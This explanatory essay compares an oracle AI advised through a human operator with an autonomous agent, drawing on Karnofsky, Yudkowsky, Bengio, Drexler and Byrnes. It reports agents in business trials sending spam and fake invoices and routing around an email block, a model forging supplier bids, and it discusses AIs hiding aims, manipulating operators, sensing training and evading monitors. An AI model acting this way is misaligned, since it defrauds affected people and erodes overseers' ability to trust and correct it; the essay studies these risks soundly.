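# Whether an oracle with a human operator is less dangerous than an autonomous AI agent

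## What is being compared: an oracle with a human operator and an autonomous AI agent

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It may describe how to cure a disease or restructure a company, but it has no bank account or email address, and nothing happens until a person acts on its answers. An autonomous AI agent chooses and carries out its own actions without anyone approving each step. It is harder to judge whether the oracle is safer, as most people first assume, when a person routinely follows its advice, because the oracle then steers the world much as an agent does.

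Suppose the owner of a firm that sells kitchen equipment wants an AI to raise its profits. In one arrangement, the AI is an oracle, which acts as an adviser. The finance director is its operator. She types in questions, reads the answers, and then makes the payments and signs the contracts herself. She and the oracle together are the pair. In the other arrangement, the same AI is an autonomous agent. The firm gives it the same instruction and full access to the firm's accounts, and nobody approves what it does. A plan is a course of action that the AI proposes, such as raising the price of spare blades by 8 percent, whether the operator or the AI carries it out.

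Autonomous AI agents already exist. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) describes Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which AIs think up businesses and compete for profit. Three leading models started 15 businesses, each with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The rules allowed no human help, and all 15 businesses lost money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a rougher trial, in which seven agents each got $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and $12,431 in fake invoices, and earned nothing. Neither trial tested an oracle with a human operator.

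Whether the pair is itself an agent depends on how "agent" is defined. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the field and found no standard definition. They quote OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and use of tools. An older textbook definition, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is broader: an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) build on this definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The pair easily meets it, since the finance director's reports are its sensors and her hands are its effectors. The question is then what changes when one part of an agent is a human.

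The dispute goes back to May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky (2012) distinguished two kinds of AI that calculate which action would best serve some goal. A "tool" displays the result to a person, whereas an "agent" carries out the action, and he thought the tool far safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied within months that an AI that only proposes plans has hidden dangers too, and that building one safely takes much the same expertise as building an agent. He left open how much is gained by passing the plans through a human. The same year, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by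 answering questions". They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remained potentially dangerous, and warned that the people around it are a weak point. Karnofsky distinguished his tool, which has no aims of its own, from an oracle, which he read as an agent locked in a box. Both only produce answers for people to read, so the word "oracle" can cover both.

### From adviser to agent

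The kitchen firm can choose how much autonomy to give its AI. With the least autonomy, the AI only gives answers. It reports that spare blades are underpriced, and the finance director decides what to do. With a little more, the AI drafts the new price list, the letter to the supplier and the payment order, and she sends them. With more still, the AI holds the passwords and could act, but it must submit a request and wait for her approval. With full autonomy, it acts alone and she receives a log of its actions.

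In daily work, sending a draft the AI wrote feels nearly the same as approving an action it requested. The difference matters when something goes wrong. If the operator is ill or the approval software fails, an AI that only writes drafts can do nothing, whereas an AI with the passwords could act alone if one check failed. Strictly speaking, then, an oracle with a human operator is limited to writing drafts, and an agent that asks for approval doesn't qualify because it can carry out the action itself.

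Engineers have been drawing up scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, devised for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, through the levels of driving automation, to the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which it adopts. Those five are named for the user's role, which is operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the first level, the user directs everything and the AI helps on request. At the fourth, the AI turns to the user only when it gets stuck or needs approval, and at the fifth, the user can only watch and, in an emergency, switch it off. Feng and colleagues take one example through all five levels, keeping the model, its tools and its surroundings fixed, to show that developers can choose the level of autonomy separately from the capability. Comparing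 an oracle with an agent requires this separation, because if the agent were also more capable, nobody could tell whether its autonomy or its capability caused the harm.

However, Feng and colleagues' scale can understate how much a human operator has handed over to an oracle, because it measures how involved the user is. At the first level, the user keeps the long-term planning. A finance director who asks an oracle for a plan to raise profits and then carries out whatever it recommends looks like a first-level user because she is busy all day, but she has handed over the planning and decides about as much as a fourth-level user. Feng and colleagues notice something similar higher up the scale. They write that an agent that needs only a simple approval from its user to start earning money poses risks close to those of an agent that needs none.

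People also move along the scale without much deliberation. A system administrator commenting under Karnofsky's post said that people in the job usually write a program that answers a question and, once the answers prove reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky allowed that an AI's developers might stop reviewing particular steps, in his example data collection, after those steps had proved to work as intended. Users can also lose track of their own role when working with an agent. Participants in a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, cited by Lassiter and Bent, were unsure of theirs, and some misjudged when they had to take over.

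### Three sources of harm

Harm can arise in three ways, and the operator matters differently in each. First, the AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers and users did not intend, and it may hide this. For example, it might give sound reasons for the firm to switch to a new payment provider but leave out that the switch would give the AI lasting access to the firm's money. Second, an honest plan may have side effects nobody asked about. For example, the AI suggests paying suppliers after 90 days instead of 30, and the firm's cash position improves as promised, but a small supplier goes bankrupt. Third, the operator may misuse the AI by getting its help with intentional harm, as when the director asks how to hide losses from the firm's bank.

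*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) draws similar distinctions according to who has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, in misalignment the AI, and in mistakes nobody. A fourth area, structural risks, covers harm that arises among many people and systems with no single one at fault. Misalignment here includes any harm that the AI knowingly causes against the developer's intent, not only harm from a hidden aim. The bankrupt supplier would therefore count if the AI foresaw the bankruptcy and knew that its developer would object. The researchers acknowledge that the areas overlap.

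Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has AIs run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores them on their final bank balance. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, a record that has since been beaten. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The testers had set profit as the goal, so the AI was not pursuing a secret one, but nobody had asked it to forge bids. A finance director who had to send such a bid herself could at least have asked where it came from, though the AI might have invented that answer too.

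If the AI has a hidden aim, the operator must judge a plan that the AI shaped to look good. If the plan is honest, only her own ignorance can keep her from spotting a problem, and she may know the small supplier personally. If she misuses the AI, she is the source of the harm, and the remaining checks are other people and the AI's own refusal. Reducing one of these risks can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

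### Four differences and a formula

The finance director differs from an AI acting alone in four ways that could matter for safety. She is slower, and she can do less in total because her working hours are limited and she cannot run copies of herself. She has her own values and may refuse a plan. She also reads each plan before carrying it out, so she may notice if it is harmful.

A simple formula helps to keep these apart:

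R = n × h × s × D

R is the expected harm in a year. The number of plans carried out per year is n, and h is the share of them that are harmful. The chance that a harmful plan passes every check is s, and D is the damage it does before somebody stops it. (Strictly, n should count the plans that come up for execution, since a plan that fails a check never happens. When only one plan in a thousand is harmful, the two counts barely differ.)

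Speed affects n, because a slow operator gets through fewer plans, and D, because harm that unfolds slowly leaves more time to stop it. Capacity and scale also affect n and D. The operator's values mainly affect s, because she may refuse a plan, but they also affect h, because she chooses the questions. Detectability lowers s if she spots the harm beforehand and D if she spots it partway through.

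An autonomous agent also faces checks, so its s is below 1. In the trial by Bottleneck Labs, email providers blocked one agent for sending too much email, and the agent switched to sending invoices through a payment service. The testers immediately voided the invoices, which kept D small.

The numbers below are invented. They illustrate how the factors combine and measure nothing. D is in arbitrary units of damage.

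| | n | h | s | D | R (harm per year) | Harm per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 0.005 |
| Pair, careful operator | 500 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Pair, after drift | 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 8 | 16 | 0.0032 |

The agent carries out 10,000 plans a year. Ten of them are harmful, five of those get through, and each does 10 units of damage, so R is 50. The careful finance director carries out 500 plans a year. On average, one is harmful every two years. She or somebody else stops nine in ten of the harmful plans, and the rest do 2 units of damage each, so R is 0.1. The director and her oracle do 500 times less harm because they carry out 20 times fewer plans, the share of harmful plans that get through (s) is 5 times smaller, and the damage from each (D) is 5 times smaller.

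After a year of good answers, the director might start reading them less closely, agreeing to bigger changes and hiring assistants to carry them out. None of these changes has to look reckless. With 5,000 plans, s at 0.4 and D at 8, R is 16. The oracle and director together are still safer than the agent, but only by a factor of about 3.

Much of the careful pair's original advantage came from carrying out fewer plans. Per plan, the pair is 25 times safer than the agent, and about 1.6 times safer after the drift. The yearly figure is the right one if the firm is content with 500 plans a year. If it needs all 10,000, it has to employ twenty careful directors, whose combined R is 2, and the advantage is 25-fold. "Less dangerous" can refer to either figure, and people who disagree about oracles may be using different ones. The per-plan comparison also requires plans of similar size, since an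 adviser's single new price list may be four hundred separate price changes for an agent.

Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors are independent, and they may well not be. If the plans the director misses are the well-disguised ones, and those also do the most damage, the true figure for the careful pair is above 0.1.

The table gives h the same value in every row, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In practice, h can differ between the oracle and the agent. The director knows things about the trade that the AI does not, and her narrower questions may bring out fewer harmful plans. But an oracle has to write the whole plan in advance, while an agent sees the result of its first step and can correct the second, and an operator bent on misuse asks for harmful plans on purpose. For the careful pair to do as much harm in a year as the agent, half of all its plans would have to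 be harmful, whereas after the drift about three in a thousand would be enough.

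## The view that a human operator makes the system much safer

Proponents of this view argue that an operator who can refuse a plan makes the system much safer than an autonomous agent, because a properly built oracle has no motive to mislead her and nothing happens unless she agrees. They have written far more about the first reason than the second, since her refusals are of little use unless the oracle answers honestly.

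### A tool with nothing to gain

Karnofsky described his tool and agent as two short programs that differ only in their second step. Both first work out, from a fixed set of data, which action would maximize some quantity. For the kitchen equipment firm, the quantity is profit, the data are its sales records, and the action might be raising the price of spare blades. The agent then takes the action, while the tool explains the calculation in a form people can use, including what the action would probably lead to along the way and which other actions scored well.

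His model for this was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from such a program, because it has no instruction to get the driver onto a particular road. It stops maximizing when the first step ends. By contrast, an AI that had the single goal of raising profit and could only act through the finance director would gain from describing the price rise in whatever words made her agree. A tool can still misread her question and put a bad option at the top of the list. But that mistake is not an attempt to deceive her, and she has some chance of catching it, particularly if she can also see the reasoning and the runners-up.

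Some people told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is a kind of action. He replied that a tool can take its data as given and list what further data would help, leaving people to decide whether to collect it. Others expected powerful AI to come from programs that rewrite themselves, and thought such programs would inevitably become agents. Karnofsky answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving its developers with a better tool. He also thought a tool could do much of the work of designing a safe agent, because people could use it to examine a proposed goal before giving that goal to an agent.

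The argument depends on the two steps being separate in the code, so that a programmer can replace "execute" with "display". Karnofsky thought this held for nearly all software in 2012 and guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence itself works this way. It is a poor description of today's language models. Developers train a network to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers that people like, and whatever weighing of options goes on happens somewhere among billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. The rewards also bring in selection for approval, the choice of plans partly by how likely people are to accept them, and Karnofsky's tool was supposed to be free of exactly that. (Critics add that displaying a plan can be dangerous even when the steps are separate.)

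### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, hopes to train the kind of system that Karnofsky expected people to program. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and estimate how likely things are, without pursuing any goal. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". He thinks both stages of current training work against honesty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training an AI to imitate people plausibly passes on human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for approval favors answers that steer the people who judge them.

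*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), treats agency as a matter of degree in three respects: what a system can do in the world, whether it prefers some outcomes to others, and how intelligent it is. They argue that removing any one of these takes away much of the danger. Restricting an oracle to answering questions limits only what it can do, and it may still have preferences about what the operator does with the answers. Scientist AI would have few ways to act and no preferences, but would be as intelligent as its developers could make it.

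The developers would first change the training data. People write to persuade and to sell as well as to inform, and an AI that learns to continue their text learns their purposes too. The developers would therefore attach a source to nearly every statement. "These blades last ten years" would become "the manufacturer's brochure stated in 2024 that these blades last ten years". The attributed version is true even if the brochure is wrong, and the AI has to estimate separately how long the blades last. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if somebody flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, the system would learn more about the people making the claims without necessarily coming to agree with them.

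The system's Predictor takes a question and some context and estimates how probable an answer is, given all the evidence. A second part generates explanations and arguments for the Predictor to evaluate. The designers can tolerate some misleading arguments as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally.

The Predictor's designers expect it to be neutral because they would score it only on how well it explains a fixed body of data, not on what happens after somebody uses its answers. Suppose the finance director asks how likely a price rise is to increase profits, and the Predictor answers 70 percent. Her decision and its result would not be used to train the Predictor that answered her, though they may appear in the data for a later version as more facts to explain. A chatbot rewarded for satisfying users can learn which answers satisfy them, but the Predictor would get no signal from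 which it could learn to prefer one of her decisions to another.

Forecasts that change the outcome are harder to deal with. If the Predictor forecasts that a supplier will go bankrupt, and the supplier's customers hear of it and leave, the forecast makes bankruptcy more likely. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask how likely the bankruptcy would be if the published forecast were 20 percent, if it were 60 percent, and so on. They acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. An operator who routinely acts on forecasts will often encounter ones that affect the outcome. She can avoid some of the difficulty by asking what would follow from a particular action, such as paying suppliers after 90 days, instead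 of asking what will happen to the firm.

Bengio and colleagues concede that their design doesn't prevent misuse. They write that somebody could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to reach some goal and continually feeding it the results of each action. Their example is a bad actor building a dangerous new weapon. The finance director does much the same every week when she asks how to raise profits, carries out the answer, reports the new sales figures and asks again. If that procedure turns the system into an agent for the weapon builder, it does so for her too. Her suppliers and customers then depend on the honesty of the answers, on any filter that blocks harmful ones and on her own judgment.

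Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the system. In a public version, they would also block questions about how people or other agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist in the user's position would do to make LSD. The same filter would presumably stop the finance director from asking what a brilliant one would do in her position. She would have to think of plans herself and use the system to check them, which is less convenient but probably safer.

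### What LawZero has published and built

Bengio founded a non-profit organization, LawZero, to build the system. LawZero's launch announcement (2025) cited evidence that leading AI models were developing deception and self-preservation. Its main theoretical result so far is the July 2026 paper on the Predictor, which addresses the worry that training could produce a dangerous system by accident. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its deployment carries too high a risk of serious harm even with a safety check that withholds risky answers. To get past that check, it would have to underestimate the harm. Under certain conditions, Bengio and colleagues prove that

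P ≤ C × F

where P is the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. To define F, imagine sorting all possible Predictors into groups by how well they fit the training data. In each group, some share would be dangerous if chance alone picked the members, and F is the largest such share in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share. With invented numbers, if F is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

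They expect F to be tiny because the harms they consider would require errors that make a dangerous course look safe, and those errors would have to be either very large or numerous and consistent with each other. Random errors would rarely line up like that. They expect C to be modest because the training doesn't reward bringing anything about, so it could favor dangerous Predictors only by coincidence.

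The reassurance is only as reliable as the estimates of C and F, which so far rest on argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. The paper also sets requirements for attaching sources to the training data but doesn't supply a finished method. It covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of it. In R = n × h × s × D, a successful Scientist AI would reduce the part of h that comes from an AI's hidden aims, but it could still bankrupt the small supplier if nothing in the evidence indicated how little cash the supplier had.

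LawZero has yet to demonstrate a working product. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, it plans to do so in 2027. It has money for the attempt, having announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany in September (LawZero, 2026). LawZero also reported that it received computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA in July to help train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI.

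LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers use one of the types of disturbance they tested in training, the researchers raise the possibility that a model could tell when it is being trained. Such a model could behave well only during training, which would make its honesty harder to verify.

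The first job planned for the Scientist AI is to monitor other companies' agents, estimating the chance that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which separate software receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions, and the Predictor checks the consequential ones before they happen. At the kitchen firm, an agent would pay the suppliers and the Predictor would check the payments, so the finance director would not be needed. If this worked, it would lower s for autonomous agents and so reduce the advantage of having an operator. Bengio's program therefore supports the claim that a lack of aims makes an AI safer more than it supports the claim that a human operator does.

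### Open agency

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, looks for a way to get usable plans from AIs that nobody fully trusts. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he criticized the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal. His essay *The Open Agency Model* (2023) describes how people could use very capable AI for large, consequential tasks without handing the whole task to one system.

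Drexler models his system on organizations, where the person who drafts a budget usually isn't the one who audits it. Several AIs propose plans, and other AIs look for flaws in them. People read the proposals and criticisms, ask for changes and choose a plan. Different people or AIs then carry out separate tasks, each with a limited scope, budget and time, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

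Suppose one AI recommends the new payment provider without mentioning that the change would give that AI lasting access to the kitchen firm's money. A second AI, assigned to find faults, wouldn't share that access and may point it out. If it misses the problem, the finance director might still approve only a one-month trial with a $5,000 limit. The second AI lowers s, and the limit lowers D. This arrangement is looser than an oracle with an operator because AIs may carry out some of the tasks themselves, but a person still makes the main choice and no single AI controls the whole task.

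Drexler doesn't need any one of these AIs to be honest, which is an advantage over Karnofsky's and Bengio's approaches, but he does need them not to fail together. If each of two critics catches 70 percent of harmful plans and their failures are independent, 9 percent get past both. If they learned from the same data and have the same blind spots, the figure could be as high as 30 percent, in which case the second critic adds nothing. Deliberate cooperation between the AIs would be worse still. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), Drexler argued that developers can make such cooperation difficult by using AIs that differ from one another and limiting what they remember and communicate. A firm that buys all its AIs from one company would lose some of that protection.

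### A rule outsiders can check

Even if oracles are safer, somebody has to keep people from building agents instead. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, responds to the objection that agents will always be more useful and that nobody can stop people from building them. Byrnes argued that whatever safe design people settle on, someone will be tempted by a more powerful and less safe one, so people will have to agree to stop somewhere. He thought it would be easier to stop at oracles, because an oracle could already give people most of what they want from advanced AI, including advice on building a better oracle or a safe agent.

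His proposed rule was "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) An outside inspector has at least a chance of verifying this by looking for network connections and machinery that the AI controls. With restrained agents, the inspector would have to judge whether an agent's effects on the world were small enough, or whether it deferred to people often enough, and a company could dispute those judgments for years.

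Byrnes also thought that an oracle was technically further from an unrestrained agent than an agent that asks permission before each action. A rogue employee might only have to delete the part that asks. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work, though he allowed that the barrier was probably not very high and might not exist. The barrier looks low with today's language models. Fornasiere and colleagues note that software around such a model can easily give it goals, and the same model can answer questions in one product and act in another. The barrier would be higher if a company had built only the oracle and kept its inner workings secure.

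Byrnes marked the post "low confidence". In 2022 he added a note that it was old, contained some errors and was "certainly not reflective of my current thinking". The note doesn't identify the errors, but the rule about pixels still seems easier to check than a rule about good behavior. But it doesn't restrict the operator. An inspector could confirm that the kitchen firm's oracle only puts text on a screen, even while the finance director typed every line into the bank's website. One commenter similarly objected that a human who remains technically in the loop may make little practical difference. Others doubted that anyone could define the systems the rule covers, since a company that wanted to keep its autonomous system would insist that it was too narrow to count.

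Another commenter suggested controlling access to computer chips, because a few factories make them and large computing centers are hard to hide. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from powerful technologies, included a similar idea in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one thing, and an oracle that can advise on anything is general and intelligent but not autonomous. He would let developers build systems like these, under rules that get stricter as a system combines more of the three properties, and would prevent developers from building systems that combine all three.

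He would also cap computing power, at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ per second for running it. For an oracle, the cap may matter more than the classification. Autonomy is usually the easiest of the three properties to add, so a very capable oracle is always close to the forbidden combination. A cap limits how dangerous the result would be if somebody broke the rule, and inspectors can check it by counting chips, without deciding what counts as autonomy. The cap also limits how good the oracle can be, and people who want the best possible advice will resent that.

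### What the case assumes

The argument that an operator makes the system much safer depends on the oracle being honest or, in Drexler's version, on the AIs not all misleading her in the same way. Byrnes stated this assumption openly. If a capable oracle has an aim of its own, reading its reasons gives the operator much less protection, because the oracle picked them to persuade her. The system could still be safer than an autonomous agent, since she might refuse for reasons the oracle failed to foresee, but this advantage is much smaller than the one Karnofsky had in mind.

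The finance director also has to read the plans and be free to reject them. This is harder than the Google Maps example suggests. A driver often knows the city, finds out within minutes whether a route is bad, and loses little by taking it. The finance director may receive a forty-page plan to reorganize the firm, face pressure from the chief executive to stop holding it up, and wait two years to learn whether it was a good plan. Karnofsky offered no evidence about how well people judge plans like that.

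Finally, the rule has to hold when competitors would gain by breaking it. Karnofsky thought that anyone who launched an agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring common sense, and that the remedy was security to stop them. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* recounts the essayist Gwern Branwen's reply that AIs limited to computation in support of humans will be less intelligent and efficient than agents. If he is right, firms will always be tempted to use agents. Suppose, using the same invented figures as before, that an autonomous agent does 50 units of harm a year and a careful operator with an oracle does 0.1. A hundred firms with careful operators do 10 units between them. If one switches to an agent, the total rises to about 60. The total would double if only about one firm in 500 switched.

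## The view that the danger lies in the plan, whoever carries it out

In that calculation, the firms with careful operators did little harm because each operator stopped nine in ten harmful plans. Several writers on AI safety doubt that anyone could stop so many if people asked an oracle for something very hard. They think a plan powerful enough to do what people can't yet do is dangerous in itself, and that it matters little whether an AI or a finance director carries it out.

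### The argument from search

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues for this view in Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation between the two on the forum LessWrong. He asks Raemon to picture a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He argues that most would fail, and that most of those that might work involve gathering resources and power, because a hard project nearly always goes better with more money, equipment and influence. Most ways of gathering power, he adds, ignore human values. "Get whatever you need" is a short instruction, while a full account of what people would not want harmed along the way is very long, so a plan that fits the first will seldom fit the second by accident.

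Wentworth thinks the problem comes from the difficulty of searching for a plan, and that people are wrong to attribute it to an AI that makes decisions. An oracle that only prints a list of plans has done the same search as an agent, so the argument applies before anyone has chosen a plan or acted on one.

Raemon suggests the obvious defense of reading the plans and rejecting the bad ones, but sees two problems with it. The reader may be unable to tell which plans are bad, and she may have to read a huge number before she finds a good one. Wentworth suspects that people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. Raemon adds that training the oracle to produce only reasonable-looking plans might not help, since some of those plans could still be harmful.

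At the kitchen equipment firm, the danger would depend mostly on how difficult the request is. If the finance director asks how to raise profits by 2 percent, dozens of ordinary, harmless plans will work. If she asks how to make the firm the world's largest seller of kitchen equipment within a year, hardly any honest plan will work, and the others that would work may involve bribery or sabotage. In the formula R = n × h × s × D, the share of harmful plans, h, rises as the question becomes more ambitious.

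The argument counts the plans that would work, but an oracle doesn't pick from them at random. A language model starts from what people have written, and most published business plans don't involve sabotage. The share of harmful plans among its answers could therefore be far smaller than their share of Wentworth's list. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, told Yudkowsky in a November 2021 discussion that he saw a real chance that the search would be aimed well enough to avoid catastrophe without much special effort. A defender of the argument can answer that no plan people have written so far has cured cancer, so an oracle that succeeds must go beyond those plans, where human examples guide it less. How much less depends on the particular AI and can't be determined by counting possible plans.

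### Explaining the plan to the operator

Yudkowsky had raised a more practical difficulty in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky. He said nobody knew how to build four parts of Karnofsky's short program: those that would work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possibility, and explain the plan to the user.

The third part alone would make the oracle more formidable than a map program. Yudkowsky compared it to Rubik's Cube, where researchers took some 30 years to find a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. They had to study the puzzle's structure and invent a new method, because no one can do that by intuition. An oracle that planned better than all of humanity would likewise have to do original research and write its own code, even if it only ever displayed the result.

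He worried most directly about the explanation. If a chess computer advises moving a pawn and its owner asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, people can't check that the protein will fold as predicted. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to keep people in charge by showing them its reasoning, but in these cases the reasoning is too long to read or too hard to verify.

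The developers could require that the user understand the plan, but then they have to define success. If they score the oracle on how accurate the finance director's beliefs are after she reads its answer, and she asks for the cheapest way to clear the firm's debts, it could tell her that the firm will certainly fail within a month. She gives up and closes the firm, the debts are written off, and the forecast proves accurate. (Yudkowsky took a grimmer medical version of this example from one of his readers.) If they score it on how good the outcome is, it may tell her something false that leads her to do the right thing. If they score it on how happy she is, its answer may lead her to take drugs. Yudkowsky argued that somebody would still have to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into mathematics, though he didn't think any one of these failures was certain.

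Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, reached a similar conclusion by considering what a list of plans would look like. The top entry would be a set of instructions to run some program, fund some laboratory and email some politician, rather than an open instruction to "kill all humans", and the reader would depend entirely on the AI's summary of where those steps led. If the developers reward summaries that people will later agree were good, the best-scoring plan might be one that alters people's minds until they agree. People also can't choose between competing summaries by reading them, because they don't know what the plans would actually lead to. They could train the AI on small problems where they know the answer and spot-check the rest, which Armstrong thought was better than nothing but not much of a safeguard.

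Yudkowsky left open the possibility that a human operator makes an oracle safer. He wrote that anyone deciding whether to build a planning oracle should understand, at a technical level, what passing its plans through a human achieves. He said he had thought about this a good deal but had made little progress in stating it precisely. The comparison between an oracle and an agent depends on how much safety the operator adds, and in 2012 Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of oracles, had no estimate of that.

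### Yudkowsky and Ngo

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated the same question with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, who was more hopeful about AIs that understand the world very well without pursuing goals in it. Ngo asked him to imagine an AI that only writes its plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how the AI would select the plans. He said that if the AI designs microscopic machines, he saw no obvious difference in safety between the AI sending the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and people reading them and retyping them into an email.

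Ngo guessed that the objection would be that people would reward plans that looked good, so the AI would learn to make plans look good. Yudkowsky replied that the problem would remain even if training avoided this. A plan that works leads from the present to some chosen result, and it has to get past whatever stands in the way. He suggested imagining a faulty, mindless time machine that emits whatever output will lead to more paperclips. People would be wrong to trust its output just because the machine wanted nothing.

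Yudkowsky conceded that a planner that considered only imaginary situations would be somewhat less dangerous, but said it would become the dangerous kind as soon as somebody described the real world to it as an imaginary case. Nate Soares, who was moderating, pointed out that many readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed there was a difference, but thought a single line of code could remove it.

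Ngo then asked whether training might produce an AI that spent 99 percent of its effort on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that for a system able to design such machines, 1 percent of its effort would be plenty for working out how to kill the operators. He also doubted that the AI's thinking would divide so neatly. Ngo suggested limiting the AI to short, high-level plans. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a safe program that printed a message telling Ngo to save the world. He thought the danger depended on how much hard thinking a plan required, and that a plan requiring none would be useless.

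The example of the retyped DNA sequence is persuasive because nobody can look at a DNA sequence and see what it will do, so the person typing it merely passes it on. The finance director who reads that spare blades should cost 8 percent more, however, understands the instruction and most of its effects. Other plans fall between these two, and an operator half understands them. Yudkowsky's claim that the human makes no obvious difference is strong when the operator can't tell what a plan will do, and it weakens as the operator understands more. He would say that all the plans worth having from a very capable AI are like the DNA sequence.

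### Selection for approval

An oracle's plan succeeds only if people are willing to carry it out to the end, and Armstrong used a simple example to show how this affects the plans an oracle offers. Suppose the most efficient way to reach some goal is to kill everybody, one person at a time, starting with Abdul and then Beatrice. An agent could start doing this itself, but people following an oracle's instructions would become suspicious and stop after the first two deaths, if not before. The plan would therefore fail, so an AI looking for plans that succeed would never propose it.

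The same reasoning that seems to favor a human operator also removes every plan that people would interrupt, and leaves the ones they can't stop once the plan has begun. Armstrong thought these would mostly be plans nobody wants to stop until it is too late. An AI searching for a workable plan therefore ends up searching for one that people find attractive, even though nobody told it to deceive anyone.

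Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oracle gives the finance director 1,000 plans, 100 of them harmful. She reads them all, rejects 90 of the harmful ones and keeps the other 910 plans, 10 of which are harmful. A plan picked at random from those 910 would be harmful about 1 percent of the time, but she would pick the one with the highest expected profit. If harmful plans make the most money, that plan is almost certainly one of the ten she missed.

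In between, the result depends on how strongly profit and harm go together. Let k be how many times likelier a given harmful plan is to come out on top than a given harmless one. After her reading, the chance that the top plan is harmful is

P = 10k ÷ (10k + 900)

Without her reading, all 100 harmful plans would still be in the running, and both tens in the formula would be hundreds.

| k | Top plan harmful if nobody reads the list | Top plan harmful after she rejects 90 |
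|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 10% |
| 90 | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 92% |

When profit is unrelated to harm, the operator's reading cuts the risk that the chosen plan is harmful by a factor of nine. When k is 1,000, she still catches 90 percent of harmful plans, but her reading lowers that risk only from 99 to 92 percent. An inspector who measured the share of harmful plans she catches would find the same 90 percent in every row.

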